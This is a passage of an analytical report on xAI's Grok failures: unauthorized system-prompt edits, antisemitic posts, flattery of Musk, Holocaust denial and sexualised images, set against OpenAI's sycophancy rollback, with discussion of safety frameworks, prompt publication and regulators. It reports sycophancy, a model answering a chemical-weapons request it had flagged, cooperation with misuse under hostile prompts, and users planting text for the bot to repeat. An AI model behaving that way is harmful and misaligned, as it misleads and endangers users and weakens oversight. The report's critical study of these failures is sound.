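|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | The bot's prompt | Code that added old instructions to the prompt | The model, through further training |
| Review before release | Someone got round it | xAI has not said | Managers overruled testers' doubts |
| Trial on a few users | None reported | None reported | Yes, with favourable results |
| First effective response | Within about a day | Bot disabled after 16.2 hours | Prompt edited after about three days |
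| Full reversal | Within about a day | Bot offline until repaired | About five days after the rollout began |

OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that night staff edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they started to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The Sunday edit is a good reason for a company to keep a fast way to change the prompt. But this is dangerous if one employee can do it alone, which is one way the May change could have reached Grok.

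Some of xAI's failures look ordinary when compared with OpenAI's. Both companies released a change without foreseeing its effects, and both ended up with a model too eager to please its users. xAI stopped the harm faster, although retraining and restoring a model takes longer than changing a prompt.

The Grok case also differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI's managers knew which update they were releasing and heard the objections before they made a bad decision. By xAI's account, employees made the February and May changes to Grok without the company's approval. xAI then had a worse failure in July, after promising better controls. xAI published the instructions it blamed, which was useful, but OpenAI also described which tests its update had passed and which warning the company had ignored. xAI did not give that information about the July update, so nobody outside the company can tell which control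 failed.

OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to announce smaller updates, having concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The July update to Grok illustrates that conclusion even better, since it was not meant to change the bot's behaviour at all.

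### Criticism from researchers at other companies

xAI launched Grok 4 the day after it disabled the bot, and it did so without a system card, also called a model card, in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. Zvi's *AI #125*, another issue of thezvi's newsletter, reproduces a thread in which Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, described xAI's handling of safety as "completely irresponsible". Barak considered "MechaHitler" the smallest of the problems. He wrote that Grok 4 gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He also objected to Grok's new "companion" characters, which he thought would deepen users' emotional dependence.

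Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing safety report "reckless" and a break from "industry best practices". TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI* describes similar complaints from researchers at other organisations.

These critics worked for xAI's competitors, as Barak acknowledged. But the report's absence was public knowledge, and Barak pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all published at least some test results. His point about weapons was supported by a user's experiment, described by Zvi, in which Grok 4 identified a request for instructions to make a chemical weapon as dangerous and illegal, then researched the subject and answered anyway.

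Barak also argued that companies need the same habits to prevent offensive posts as to prevent catastrophes: testing models, publishing the results and monitoring what happens after release. The Grok incidents support part of this argument, because the control that failed to stop a political instruction in May could also have failed to stop an edit that removed a safety rule. However, Fortune mentions a report by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that found no major AI company was adequately managing the risks of advanced models.

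Sarah Constantin, whom Zvi quotes, distinguished two explanations that many critics had not separated. xAI may have been careless, or nobody may know how to guarantee that a model will never call itself "MechaHitler", or both. Customers and public opinion can help correct carelessness, but the second problem needs research. The GPT-4o episode suggests that both explanations are partly true. A company can run many tests and still miss a fault, but xAI had also failed to enforce its own review.

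xAI seems not to have answered the researchers point by point. Its statement of 11 July had already described its testing in general terms, without results. On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, it published a card for Grok 4 together with a risk management framework, a document that sets out how a company handles the dangers of its models.

### What xAI's risk frameworks cover

In its February 2025 draft of the framework, xAI (2025) covered only future models that were not yet in development, and promised an updated version within three months. The company missed that deadline in May, according to the news report *XAI on Grok's White Genocide Claims*. The report also mentions that the non-profit SaferAI had called xAI's risk management "very weak" in a study.

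The final version of xAI's safety framework (xAI, 2025) concentrated on catastrophes, such as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction that kills more than a hundred people. Under it, xAI could release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. AI Lab Watch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misbehaviour and that the framework reduces risk very little. AI Lab Watch had received no reply from xAI.

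xAI did not mention the review of prompt changes, although it had promised to strengthen that review three months earlier. The system prompt appears in the framework only as a safeguard, through which the company tells its models to refuse dangerous requests and not to deceive users. But if a prompt is a safeguard, anyone who can edit it can also weaken it. The company evidently relied on it, since an update to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that xAI had apparently added instructions against misuse to the prompt in late August.

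In the framework, xAI treats the public bot as an advantage for safety, writing that it monitors Grok's conversations on X, responds rapidly and so discovers risks sooner. It also wrote that its models "do not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world use, referring to deception and sycophancy. Yet xAI explained the July posts by saying that the bot reinforced users' leanings, which is close to a definition of sycophancy.

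xAI soon broke the new rules, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, when it released a programming model called Grok Code Fast 1. AI Lab Watch had pointed out that the limit on dishonesty has no exception for particular uses.

Later versions are more detailed. In December 2025, under a new Californian law, xAI (2025) assigned its "risk owners", the staff responsible for particular risks, to carry out periodic audits and to monitor for serious incidents using automatic alerts and public comments on X. The company also described pre-release reviews of a model's test results and safeguards, but these did not cover edits to its instructions.

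The version of 30 June 2026 comes closer to the problem, because it lists insiders among the threats that xAI's security measures should address and promises to give staff only the access they need (xAI, 2026). Applying this rule to prompts would have made the May change harder. However, xAI discusses access as part of protecting models, personal data and users' content, and does not mention permission to edit a prompt. It also lists events that may lead it to test a model again, including an updated model, a serious incident and a riskier use. A new system prompt is not on the list, although xAI could treat a major edit as a reason to reconsider whether the model's risks were still acceptable.

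### What the model cards test

xAI has reported more tests since 2025, and some of them bear on the Grok incidents. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) includes attacks on the model's refusals through both the user's message and the system prompt. The model gave in to at most 2 per cent of either kind.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a less reassuring result. In one set of tests, models worked through simulated tasks under a system prompt that encouraged misuse. Grok 4.20 cooperated with the misuse in 32 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent for Grok 4 and 20 per cent for Grok 4.1. xAI calls this a side effect of training the model to follow system prompts better. The same training can make an assistant more reliable in normal use, but it leaves less resistance if someone inserts a bad instruction. These tests involved harmful tasks, so they do not show how the model would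 respond to an order to promote a conspiracy theory.

Another test in that card most closely resembles the July failure. xAI took real conversations and gave the user one of two opposite beliefs, for example that aliens are or are not real, then checked whether the model's answer changed substantially. The answer did so in 35 per cent of pairs for Grok 4.20 and 36 per cent for Grok 4, which is almost no improvement. However, the users in xAI's example are merely opinionated, whereas the threads of 8 July were full of hatred.

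xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, reports very low rates of harmful answers and describes several layers of protection, with the system prompt as one of them. It lists no test of hostile threads on X and no procedure for testing a new prompt. The filters it describes cover child abuse material, self-harm, weapons and cyberattacks, with no mention of hate speech. Grok 4.6 was not yet running on X when the company published the card, so the bot may have had other safeguards. The company has since released a newer model, Grok 4.7, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.

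A model card can describe only the prompts that a company used in its tests. If staff edit the prompt a week later, the results may no longer apply. To keep them valid, xAI would have to repeat the relevant tests after each significant edit, and it does not commit to doing so in any of these frameworks or cards.

### Changes that the owner wants

Restricted access and review protect a company from its employees, but they do much less to protect users from the person who runs the company. xAI called the May change "unauthorized", which implies that it could have properly released the same wording if someone with enough authority had approved it.

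Musk openly used his authority over Grok in 2025, for example when he promised to correct its answer about Western civilisation. The Decoder, summarising the *New York Times* analysis, reports that xAI repeatedly altered the public version of Grok to favour conservative positions, often after direct feedback from Musk. xAI has not said what review those changes received. A reviewer could have checked them for mistakes, but would have needed unusual confidence to reject one on the grounds that the company's owner was wrong.

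A company is entitled to decide some of this, such as whether its chatbot is blunt or conservative, just as a newspaper can choose its editorial line. A harder case arises when the owner wants a change that testers believe will produce false or hateful answers. OpenAI faced a milder form of this conflict in April, when its managers overruled the expert testers. Its promise to let such concerns block a release is an improvement, but the same managers could presumably set it aside.

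The frameworks do not give anyone at xAI the power to refuse a release. Risk owners are responsible for reducing risks, but xAI does not name them or say that they can stop a release. In the June 2026 version, the company promises to release a model only if its risks are "acceptable", but does not say who decides. The short section on governance mentions legal and compliance reviews but no independent board. Since August 2025, xAI has promised to let employees report breaches of its framework anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. This does little for an employee who wants to report a bad prompt, because the framework has no rule about prompts.

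California's law has the same gap. It requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies, as Drew explains, so its force depends partly on what a company chooses to put in them. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. An order to make Grok question the Holocaust would fall far below that threshold. Judging by the published documents, an employee who received such an order could object, resign or tell the public, but could not block it.

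## Publishing the system prompt, and what outsiders can check

Publishing a system prompt gives people outside the company a chance to notice a bad instruction that an employee could not block. xAI promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's prompts for this purpose. In July, readers of the published files found the "politically incorrect" line within days, but the files did not contain the instructions that xAI later blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler.

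### What xAI put on GitHub

The grok-prompts repository is a public folder of text files. GitHub records every change as a "commit", with a date and a comparison of the old and new wording. In November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, the repository held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the @grok bot and a feature that explains posts on X. It also held short passages that xAI inserts when other companies' software uses a Grok model. xAI's staff updated the files by hand. The public could comment and suggest edits, and in autumn 2025 xAI's GitHub page showed 46 open comments and 25 proposed changes.

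The commits let reporters read the "politically incorrect" line in full, see that xAI had deleted it and watch it return. Neumann and colleagues reproduce these edits, which show that the wording changed. The original encouraged politically incorrect claims, telling Grok that its response "should not shy away from" them. The later version only permitted them, saying that a response "can be politically incorrect" if well substantiated. The dated prompts were also useful for experiments such as the *New York Times* test.

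### The missing instructions

Published templates have slots that software fills in at run time, so the file alone does not determine the full prompt the model receives. Even an up-to-date file would have omitted the lines that xAI blamed for the July posts, and Willison did not find one of them in the published history. For three days, the file also led most observers to blame the wrong line, the one they could see.

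Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, called xAI's manual updating inadequate and asked for the repository to update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Grok 4 Heavy's refusal to reveal its prompt may have been only a display fault, but it looked bad because Babuschkin had once written, in a post that had disappeared by July, that "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do".

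xAI later stopped updating the repository regularly. In late October 2025 the most recent change was from 2 September. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks public code, showed around the end of May 2026 that the last commit was six months old. It rated the project inactive, although the description on the same page still called it "actively updated".

The last known commit therefore dates from about the end of November 2025. xAI has since released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, but there is no sign that it has added the prompts these models use on X or in the Grok app to the repository. As of late 2026, the repository appears to hold only old prompts, so readers cannot use it to find out what instructions the @grok bot now follows.

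Anyone who wants a newer prompt has to get the model to reveal it or trust someone who says they have done so. *System Prompts Leaks*, a community collection, includes prompts attributed to Grok 4.2, ChatGPT and Gemini.

### The case for compulsory publication

In May 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommended in *Make The Prompt Public* that all AI companies publish their prompts and that governments consider requiring it. The group argued that retraining a model takes weeks or months of careful work, so a rogue employee or an impulsive chief executive is more likely to edit the prompt. Publishing it would therefore expose the quickest kind of abuse. The group reprinted Grok's unconfirmed version of the May instruction, which told the bot to include the "white genocide" view "even if the query is unrelated". Anyone who read that line in a published prompt would have seen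 the problem at once.

A company willing to take longer could train the bias into the model without changing the prompt. The forecasters therefore also want companies to publish the "model spec", a document that sets out the values training should give a model. They worry less about blatant propaganda than about an assistant that subtly steers users towards its owner's opinions or an advertiser's product. In the longer term, they expect AI systems to gain great power over the economy. Who controls that power could then depend on whether the spec tells a system to obey the chief executive personally. This last argument depends on their forecasts, but the February incident is enough to support publishing prompts.

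They see an opportunity for countries with little AI industry of their own. If any large market required disclosure, companies would in effect have to disclose everywhere.

Renée DiResta, who studies propaganda, also thinks owners should make their models' values visible. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, she argues that every model carries its owner's values and that nobody can remove them. She compares Grok with Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 drew Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazi soldiers. The AI Futures Project traces those pictures to a hidden instruction that asked for a mix of genders and ethnicities and told the model not to reveal it. Musk attacked Google over the episode. Hidden instructions are therefore a problem for more than one company and more than one side in politics.

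DiResta asks for published prompts with a version history and for audit trails of a model's outputs. She also wants companies to announce when they manually adjust a model's behaviour in response to the news, a regulator or an executive's decision. This requirement would cover cases such as Musk's promise to correct Grok's answer about Western civilisation, whether xAI changed the prompt or another part of the system.

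### Objections and replies

Companies may want to keep a valuable prompt secret to protect their methods, but secrecy gives little protection against competitors if a user can extract the prompt in a few minutes. OpenAI built ChatGPT's "study mode", which tutors students instead of just answering, from instructions written with teachers. Willison obtained what he believes is the full text by asking for it in several ways and getting the same result each time. Trade secrets are a stronger reason for withholding a model's code or training methods. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman behind a transparency bill for the largest models, accepts that companies should not have to give away their "secret sauce".

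Publication could also make a model easier to manipulate, because someone who knows the exact wording of a safeguard can look for gaps in it. The AI Futures Project would let companies black out dangerous passages, such as a list of bomb-making techniques, if outside experts confirmed that the hidden text contained nothing else. Keeping ordinary instructions secret offers little protection. The most popular collection of extracted prompts that Neumann and colleagues used had 65,900 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, in July 2025. Determined attackers can often find the text there, while most users never see an official version.

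In Neumann and colleagues' survey, 73 per cent of respondents considered the security risk a valid concern, yet 89 per cent wanted some transparency. Only 27 per cent wanted the full prompt, and 23 per cent preferred a summary. The survey shows that people would accept some risk in exchange for openness, but it does not measure the size of that risk.

A harder objection to answer is that a published prompt creates false confidence, because a company could publish one text and use another. The AI Futures Project replies that regulators, investors and journalists punish lies more harshly than silence, and that legal protection for whistleblowers would help to expose such lies. This is a reasonable answer to fraud, but it does not address the July incident. By xAI's account, nobody had lied, and the staff who published the template did not know that other code was adding to it. The project concedes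 in a footnote to its essay that the South African instruction might also have entered through a separate tool, which would make publishing the prompt irrelevant.

DiResta feared that xAI's openness would be "transparency theater" and would end if it embarrassed Musk. xAI kept publishing through July, when the files badly embarrassed the company. It later stopped, which fits her prediction better, but xAI does not seem to have explained why, and staff may simply have stopped making the manual updates.

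A published prompt also doesn't show how the model was trained. In April 2025, Grok's answers about misinformation changed although xAI said the prompt had not. Publishing the spec would help, but a spec describes only how a company intends its model to behave. If training made Grok prone to praise Hitler, xAI would not have known to include that in the spec.

These objections limit what publication can achieve, but they do not justify keeping the prompt secret. Publication works best against a deliberate instruction that goes through the company's normal process, like the "politically incorrect" line. It is much less effective against someone who evades that process, and it does nothing about a fault the company has not noticed.

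### What other companies publish

When the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies in November 2025, only Anthropic and xAI published the prompts for their most advanced systems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not. Anthropic has released the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has promised to log changes. But the published text omits the descriptions of Claude's tools, so it too is only part of what the model receives.

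By April 2026 xAI had apparently stopped publishing the system prompts of its public chat systems. In a note collected in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that still did.

Anthropic, like xAI with its February instruction to Grok about Musk and Trump, has told its chatbot how to handle a political matter in which the company had a stake. Its August 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5 covers the American export controls that had led Anthropic to suspend two of its own models in June. Claude should give a fair account of the controls, keep its opinions to itself and point users to Anthropic's statement. Because the prompt is public, readers can judge whether sending people to the company's own statement is fair.

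Companies are more open about their programming tools. OpenAI's public code for Codex includes the tool's instructions, one of which is not to mention goblins unless they are clearly relevant. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, reported that xAI had released the code and prompts of its own tool, Grok Build. xAI released them in July 2026, a day after users protested that the tool could upload entire folders from their computers. It published everything in a single commit, so outsiders cannot see earlier changes to the instructions. Programming tools run on customers' machines, where skilled users could often find the instructions anyway, so companies lose less by publishing them.

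Users of consumer chatbots still learn about some of the bots' instructions only by accident. In October 2026 Wired reported that WhatsApp's help pages had leaked hidden instructions for a Meta chatbot. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Meta’s hidden WhatsApp chatbot instructions reveal a troubling practice*, says the instructions discouraged the bot from telling users about their privacy rights and legal remedies. His newsletter credits the commentary to ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence for what the instructions contained.

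### Rules on disclosure

The clearest requirement is in the European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to report how they intend a model to behave, including by "providing the system prompt". But the code is voluntary, and the report goes to the EU's AI Office, which does not have to publish it.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires federal agencies buying language models to request a usage policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency that decides it needs more information may also request other items, including the system prompt, but this would not make the prompt public. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

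It also repeats an exception from Trump's July 2025 executive order against "woke" AI. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A company could therefore argue that a partisan instruction is acceptable if it is published. That would encourage openness, but an agency could still end up with a slanted chatbot.

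In June 2026, the General Services Administration proposed a stricter contract clause for public comment in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the clause would forbid contractors from deliberately embedding partisan judgments, and that it lists system prompts as one way of doing so. Contractors would have to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes, and would have seven days to report any change they found had made answers more biased or safeguards weaker. However, contractors could withhold trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and a company might claim that its prompt is one.

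In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) find that the twelve state chatbot laws passed so far focus on telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting children, responding to crises and preventing bots from posing as licensed professionals. Neither these laws nor the federal purchasing rules would require xAI to show the public the text the @grok bot is given.

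### How outsiders could verify a prompt

If xAI published prompts automatically, as Willison proposed, the software that puts a prompt into use would also post it on GitHub. In May, this might have exposed the inserted text soon after 3:15 AM, but whoever got around the review could also have bypassed the publishing step. In July, it would have shown nothing unless xAI had published the assembled instructions, including everything the code added.

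A signed log could cover the assembled text without revealing it immediately. For each version of its instructions, the company would calculate a fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. It would add the time, sign the record with a secret digital key and send it to several outside organisations, so that it could not quietly rewrite the record later. The company would have to leave details such as the date and the user's post out of the fingerprinted text, or the fingerprint would change with every reply.

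In May, such a log would have recorded an unfamiliar fingerprint during the night. If it had kept a separate fingerprint for each line, anyone could also have tested whether the text Grok gave Zeynep Tufekci was genuine. In July, the log would have shown new instructions at about 11 PM on the Monday, with no matching change on GitHub. When xAI published the eleven lines on 11 July, outsiders could have checked them against the log. They could also have learned whether the bot's instructions had changed before the Hollywood replies, which is still unknown.

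A signature proves that the company vouched for a text and has not altered the record since, but not that the model received that text. The software could, through a fault or by design, log one prompt and send the model another. An outsider would have to inspect the servers and code to rule that out.

An outside auditor with that access could find out things that no published file would show. After the May incident, an auditor could have checked the edit records to see whose account was used to make the change and how it avoided review, and asked staff whether anyone had ordered it. After July, the auditor could have repeated xAI's ablations and examined what the company changed around 4 July, including the model and the search software. An audit takes time, so it would not have stopped either incident early. Its value also depends on whether xAI could choose the auditor or suppress the findings.

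Repeated behavioural tests need no access at all. Researchers ask the public bot the same questions every hour and look for sudden changes. Suppose they had sent it 20 everyday questions an hour in May. At the response rate measured later that year, it would have answered about 12. If a quarter of its replies had wandered off to South Africa, the chance of catching at least one within the hour would have been

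1 − 0.75^12 ≈ 97 per cent

The true proportion is unknown, but even a much lower one would have become obvious by breakfast in California, hours before reporters noticed.

The choice of test questions matters more for July. Asking Grok regularly who runs Hollywood could have revealed the change on the Saturday, two days before the code update that xAI blamed. Polite questions would probably have missed the effect of the appended instructions, which xAI said made the bot copy the posts around it. To detect that effect, testers would have had to post antisemitic threads publicly or persuade xAI to give them a private copy of the bot.

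Testers would also need to know how much the answers normally vary, because the bot's search results change from hour to hour. They should keep some questions secret so that a company cannot prepare for them. The draft American contract clause would allow the government to do this. A sudden change in the answers would still not identify its cause. On 8 July, users might have found the cause by getting Grok to print its instructions, as users had in February, but most people were studying the file on GitHub.

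## After the fixes: later failures, and the response of governments and customers

In July 2025 xAI deleted the appended instructions and rewrote the code that had added them to the prompt. No later episode appears to have matched the scale of the 8 July posts. But in November Grok generated replies to French-speaking users claiming that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. That month it also generated text describing Musk as fitter than a professional athlete. Some governments investigated xAI, and the American government bought its products. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have published a finding on what caused the May or July 2025 posts, or to have fined xAI for them.

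### Praise for Musk

On 20 November 2025, X users noticed that Grok ranked Musk above almost anyone they compared him with. It wrote that he "edges out" the basketball player LeBron James "in holistic fitness" and that he was funnier than the comedian Jerry Seinfeld. Users then competed to elicit the silliest comparison in Musk's favour, and Grok wrote that he would have risen from the dead faster than Jesus. The next day Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had worded their questions to produce such replies. Many of the replies then disappeared.

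Musk's explanation fits the question about Jesus but not the flattery that users reported in answers to unrelated questions. The timing suggests that xAI had caused the problem itself, because it had released a new model, Grok 4.1, three days earlier, after quietly testing it on live traffic in the first half of the month. Replacing the model is an operator-level change even if nobody instructs the new model to praise the owner. Grok 4 had already used Musk's opinions as a guide to its own, and further training could have turned that deference into flattery.

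Testers could help separate the two explanations by asking the same questions with another famous name in place of Musk's. If leading questions were to blame, Grok should flatter that person too. xAI does not seem to have published such a test.

Landymore (2026), in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, describes a post from a year later in which Grok criticised Musk, its owner, for being friendly with a Nazi on X. One post is weak evidence of how Grok usually answers, but it suggests that the flattery of Musk was not permanent.

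### Holocaust denial in French

In a more serious case, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", not for mass murder, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. More than a million people died at the camp, most of them Jews. Holocaust deniers have used Grok's argument for decades, and The JC (2025) compared the reply to remarks by David Irving, one of the best known deniers.

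Grok later posted that the reply had been wrong and had been deleted. Newser's *France Has Beef With Musk's Grok Over Auschwitz Posts* notes that X added no clarification and that Grok gave accurate answers about Auschwitz when the Associated Press tested it.

Nobody has established the cause, but the thread Grok was replying to may have influenced its answer. The JC reports that a user had asked Grok to comment under a post about a French neo-Nazi. In July, xAI had blamed three lines of instructions for making the bot reinforce the leanings of a thread. xAI had removed those lines by November, so if the thread influenced Grok again, the weakness would lie partly in the model or in the material it retrieved. The accurate answers in the later tests are consistent with this explanation, since the testers presumably asked their questions outside the thread, but they are equally consistent with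 a quick repair by xAI.

The reply also got past the controls that xAI had announced. It contained no slurs and read like a technical note about ventilation, so a filter that looks for hateful language could easily have missed it. The monitoring team that xAI promised in May didn't catch it quickly either. The comments were still visible after a million views, according to *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Times of Israel.

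### Failures caused by users and missing filters

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it complied. Euronews (2026) reported that Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real women and underage girls within weeks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images showing child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more.

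Users asked openly for the images and the company had no filter strong enough to block them, which is enough to explain this failure without a hidden instruction or forgotten code. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but later investigations found that the restrictions did not fully work. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on the company's platform.

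The scandal also drew attention to the size of Grok's safety team. According to internal documents described in the press and cited by Vergnolle, the team had two or three people for most of 2025, probably including May and July. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes at least 4.2 full-time employees (168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours each), so the team alone could not have provided the round-the-clock monitoring that xAI promised in May. xAI may have assigned this work to other staff, but it has not said so.

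The company has tended to hold users responsible. Musk said that anyone who made illegal images with Grok would "suffer consequences". Masnick and Bode report on the technology site Techdirt that xAI sued one such user in July 2026, while it was facing lawsuits over the images. Virginia and Oregon also sued xAI in November 2026. Users who asked for illegal images bear responsibility for them, but only the company could have built the filter that Grok lacked.

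Users played a larger part in a failure in August 2026, when Grok accused Musk, without basis, of a sexual crime and called on people to kill him. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026) explains that users had put these claims in their X profiles and got the model to repeat them. This is the same kind of attack as the planted posts of 2025.

| Failure | Most likely cause | What else contributed |
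|---|---|---|
| Praise for Musk, November 2025 | A change by xAI, probably the new model | Users who invented absurd contests |
| Holocaust denial in French, November 2025 | Not established; the thread may have steered the reply | Filters and monitoring that missed it |
| Sexualised images, December 2025 and January 2026 | Missing filters | Users who asked for the images |
| Call to kill Musk, August 2026 | Text that users planted in their profiles | A model that repeated planted text |

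Grok has also continued to rely too readily on posts on X, which is one of the suspected causes of the Steinberg reply. In September 2025 it named an innocent Canadian man as the killer of the activist Charlie Kirk, repeating a claim from an account impersonating a television station. In April 2026 it described two candidates for governor of Kyoto as tied in a newspaper's poll, although the newspaper had reported that one was ahead.

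The quality of the posts around the bot therefore matters to its safety. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the British media regulator, was still concerned in October 2026 about how X handled illegal hate and terrorist content.

### The Anti-Defamation League's test

Individual replies cannot show whether Grok is worse than other chatbots, because Grok answers in public and people watch it more closely. The ADL, which had briefly tested Grok in July 2025, published a broader comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta's Llama and the Chinese model DeepSeek in January 2026.

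The researchers held more than 25,000 chats on 37 topics, and people and AI systems assessed the answers, according to Jewish Insider (2026). The chats covered traditional tropes about Jews, hostility to Zionism or Zionists, and extremist narratives and conspiracy theories. Some used images or longer conversations. *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots* (Tom's Guide) reports that Claude came first with 80 points out of 100 and Grok last with 21.

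If the researchers divided the chats evenly, each model had about 4,200, far too many for chance to explain a gap of 59 points. But the score measures how well a model recognises and counters hateful narratives. A model that neutrally summarised a conspiracy theory could lose points without endorsing it, so 21 out of 100 does not mean that Grok gave antisemitic answers 79 per cent of the time. People also disagree about when criticism of Zionism is antisemitic, and a model could score lower because it classified such criticism differently from the ADL.

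The ranking is still good evidence that Grok was weaker than its competitors at rejecting this material. It supports the argument that training had left Grok more vulnerable to bad instructions than other models, but it does not show how the @grok bot behaves in a hostile thread. The six models together did best with tropes such as Jewish control of the media, which the bot had repeated on 5 July 2025.

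### Poland, Turkey and the American Congress

Two days after the Hitler posts, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a complaint from Poland. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the Polish digital minister, had asked it to investigate Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (heise online, *Anti-Semitic attacks by X-KI Grok*). Euronews' *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments* (2025) wrongly dates Grok's reply doubting the number of Holocaust victims to the Tuesday of the Hitler posts. That reply dates from May, so the error makes the two episodes look like one.

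In Turkey, the complaint was about Grok's insults. Accounts differ on whether a court ordered telecom authorities to block Grok or only about 50 of its posts. Prosecutors in Ankara also opened an investigation, according to Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026). Insulting the president can carry a four-year prison sentence there. The court could remove the posts without asking why Grok had written them, so its order does not help explain the cause.

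On 21 July 2025 fourteen US senators and two members of the House of Representatives wrote to Musk to ask about the cause, in a letter released by Senator Hickenlooper's office. They wanted to know what xAI tested before each update, whether the tests covered antisemitism and whether staff had seen warning signs before 14 May or 4 July. They also asked which of the checks promised in May the company had introduced. They asked for answers by 11 August, and it is unclear whether xAI sent any.

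The letter included questions about the 4 July improvement, which xAI has never explained, but none about the 7 July code update, which the company had already blamed. xAI could have answered every question about specific updates without mentioning the code that added the old instructions.

The letter also says the bot had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. This is one of the few figures for how often the fault appeared. If the bot was posting at its late August rate of about 26,000 replies an hour, the trope appeared in roughly 0.4 per cent of them.

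### The investigations in Brussels and Paris

On 14 July 2025 the European Commission called in representatives of xAI for a technical meeting the next day, as Kolodny reported in *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts*. On 19 September it sent X a formal request for information about Grok. The request included questions about the antisemitic posts of mid-2025, according to a Commission press release reprinted by IT-Online. The Commission has not published the answers.

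In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros over misleading blue checkmarks, advertising and researchers' access to data, not over Grok's posts. X has asked an EU court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in that case, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

The sexualised images prompted a stronger response. The Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026 (VOI, *EU Orders X to Keep Grok-Related Documents Until End of 2026*). In a briefing covered by The Record, a spokesman said the Commission had already questioned X about Holocaust material. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Sexual images were the main example in the announcement, but Henna Virkkunen, the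 commissioner in charge, told Euronews that her staff were also analysing other risks.

That investigation was still open in early December 2026 and could eventually cover the July posts. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. She examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that each version of Grok is either part of X or a related system that X has to assess, though X might argue that a chatbot is a separate service. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) argues that the law has a gap, because the Commission has clear powers over a platform that includes an AI system but not over the system itself. The gap matters least for the @grok bot, which posts on X under its own account.

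French prosecutors have gone further. They had been investigating X over its algorithm since January 2025, and in November they added the Auschwitz reply to the case. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) records that they searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026 and summoned Musk for an interview on 20 April. The German broadcaster DW reports that they also summoned employees as witnesses. X denied any wrongdoing. Musk called the search a "political attack" and did not attend the interview.

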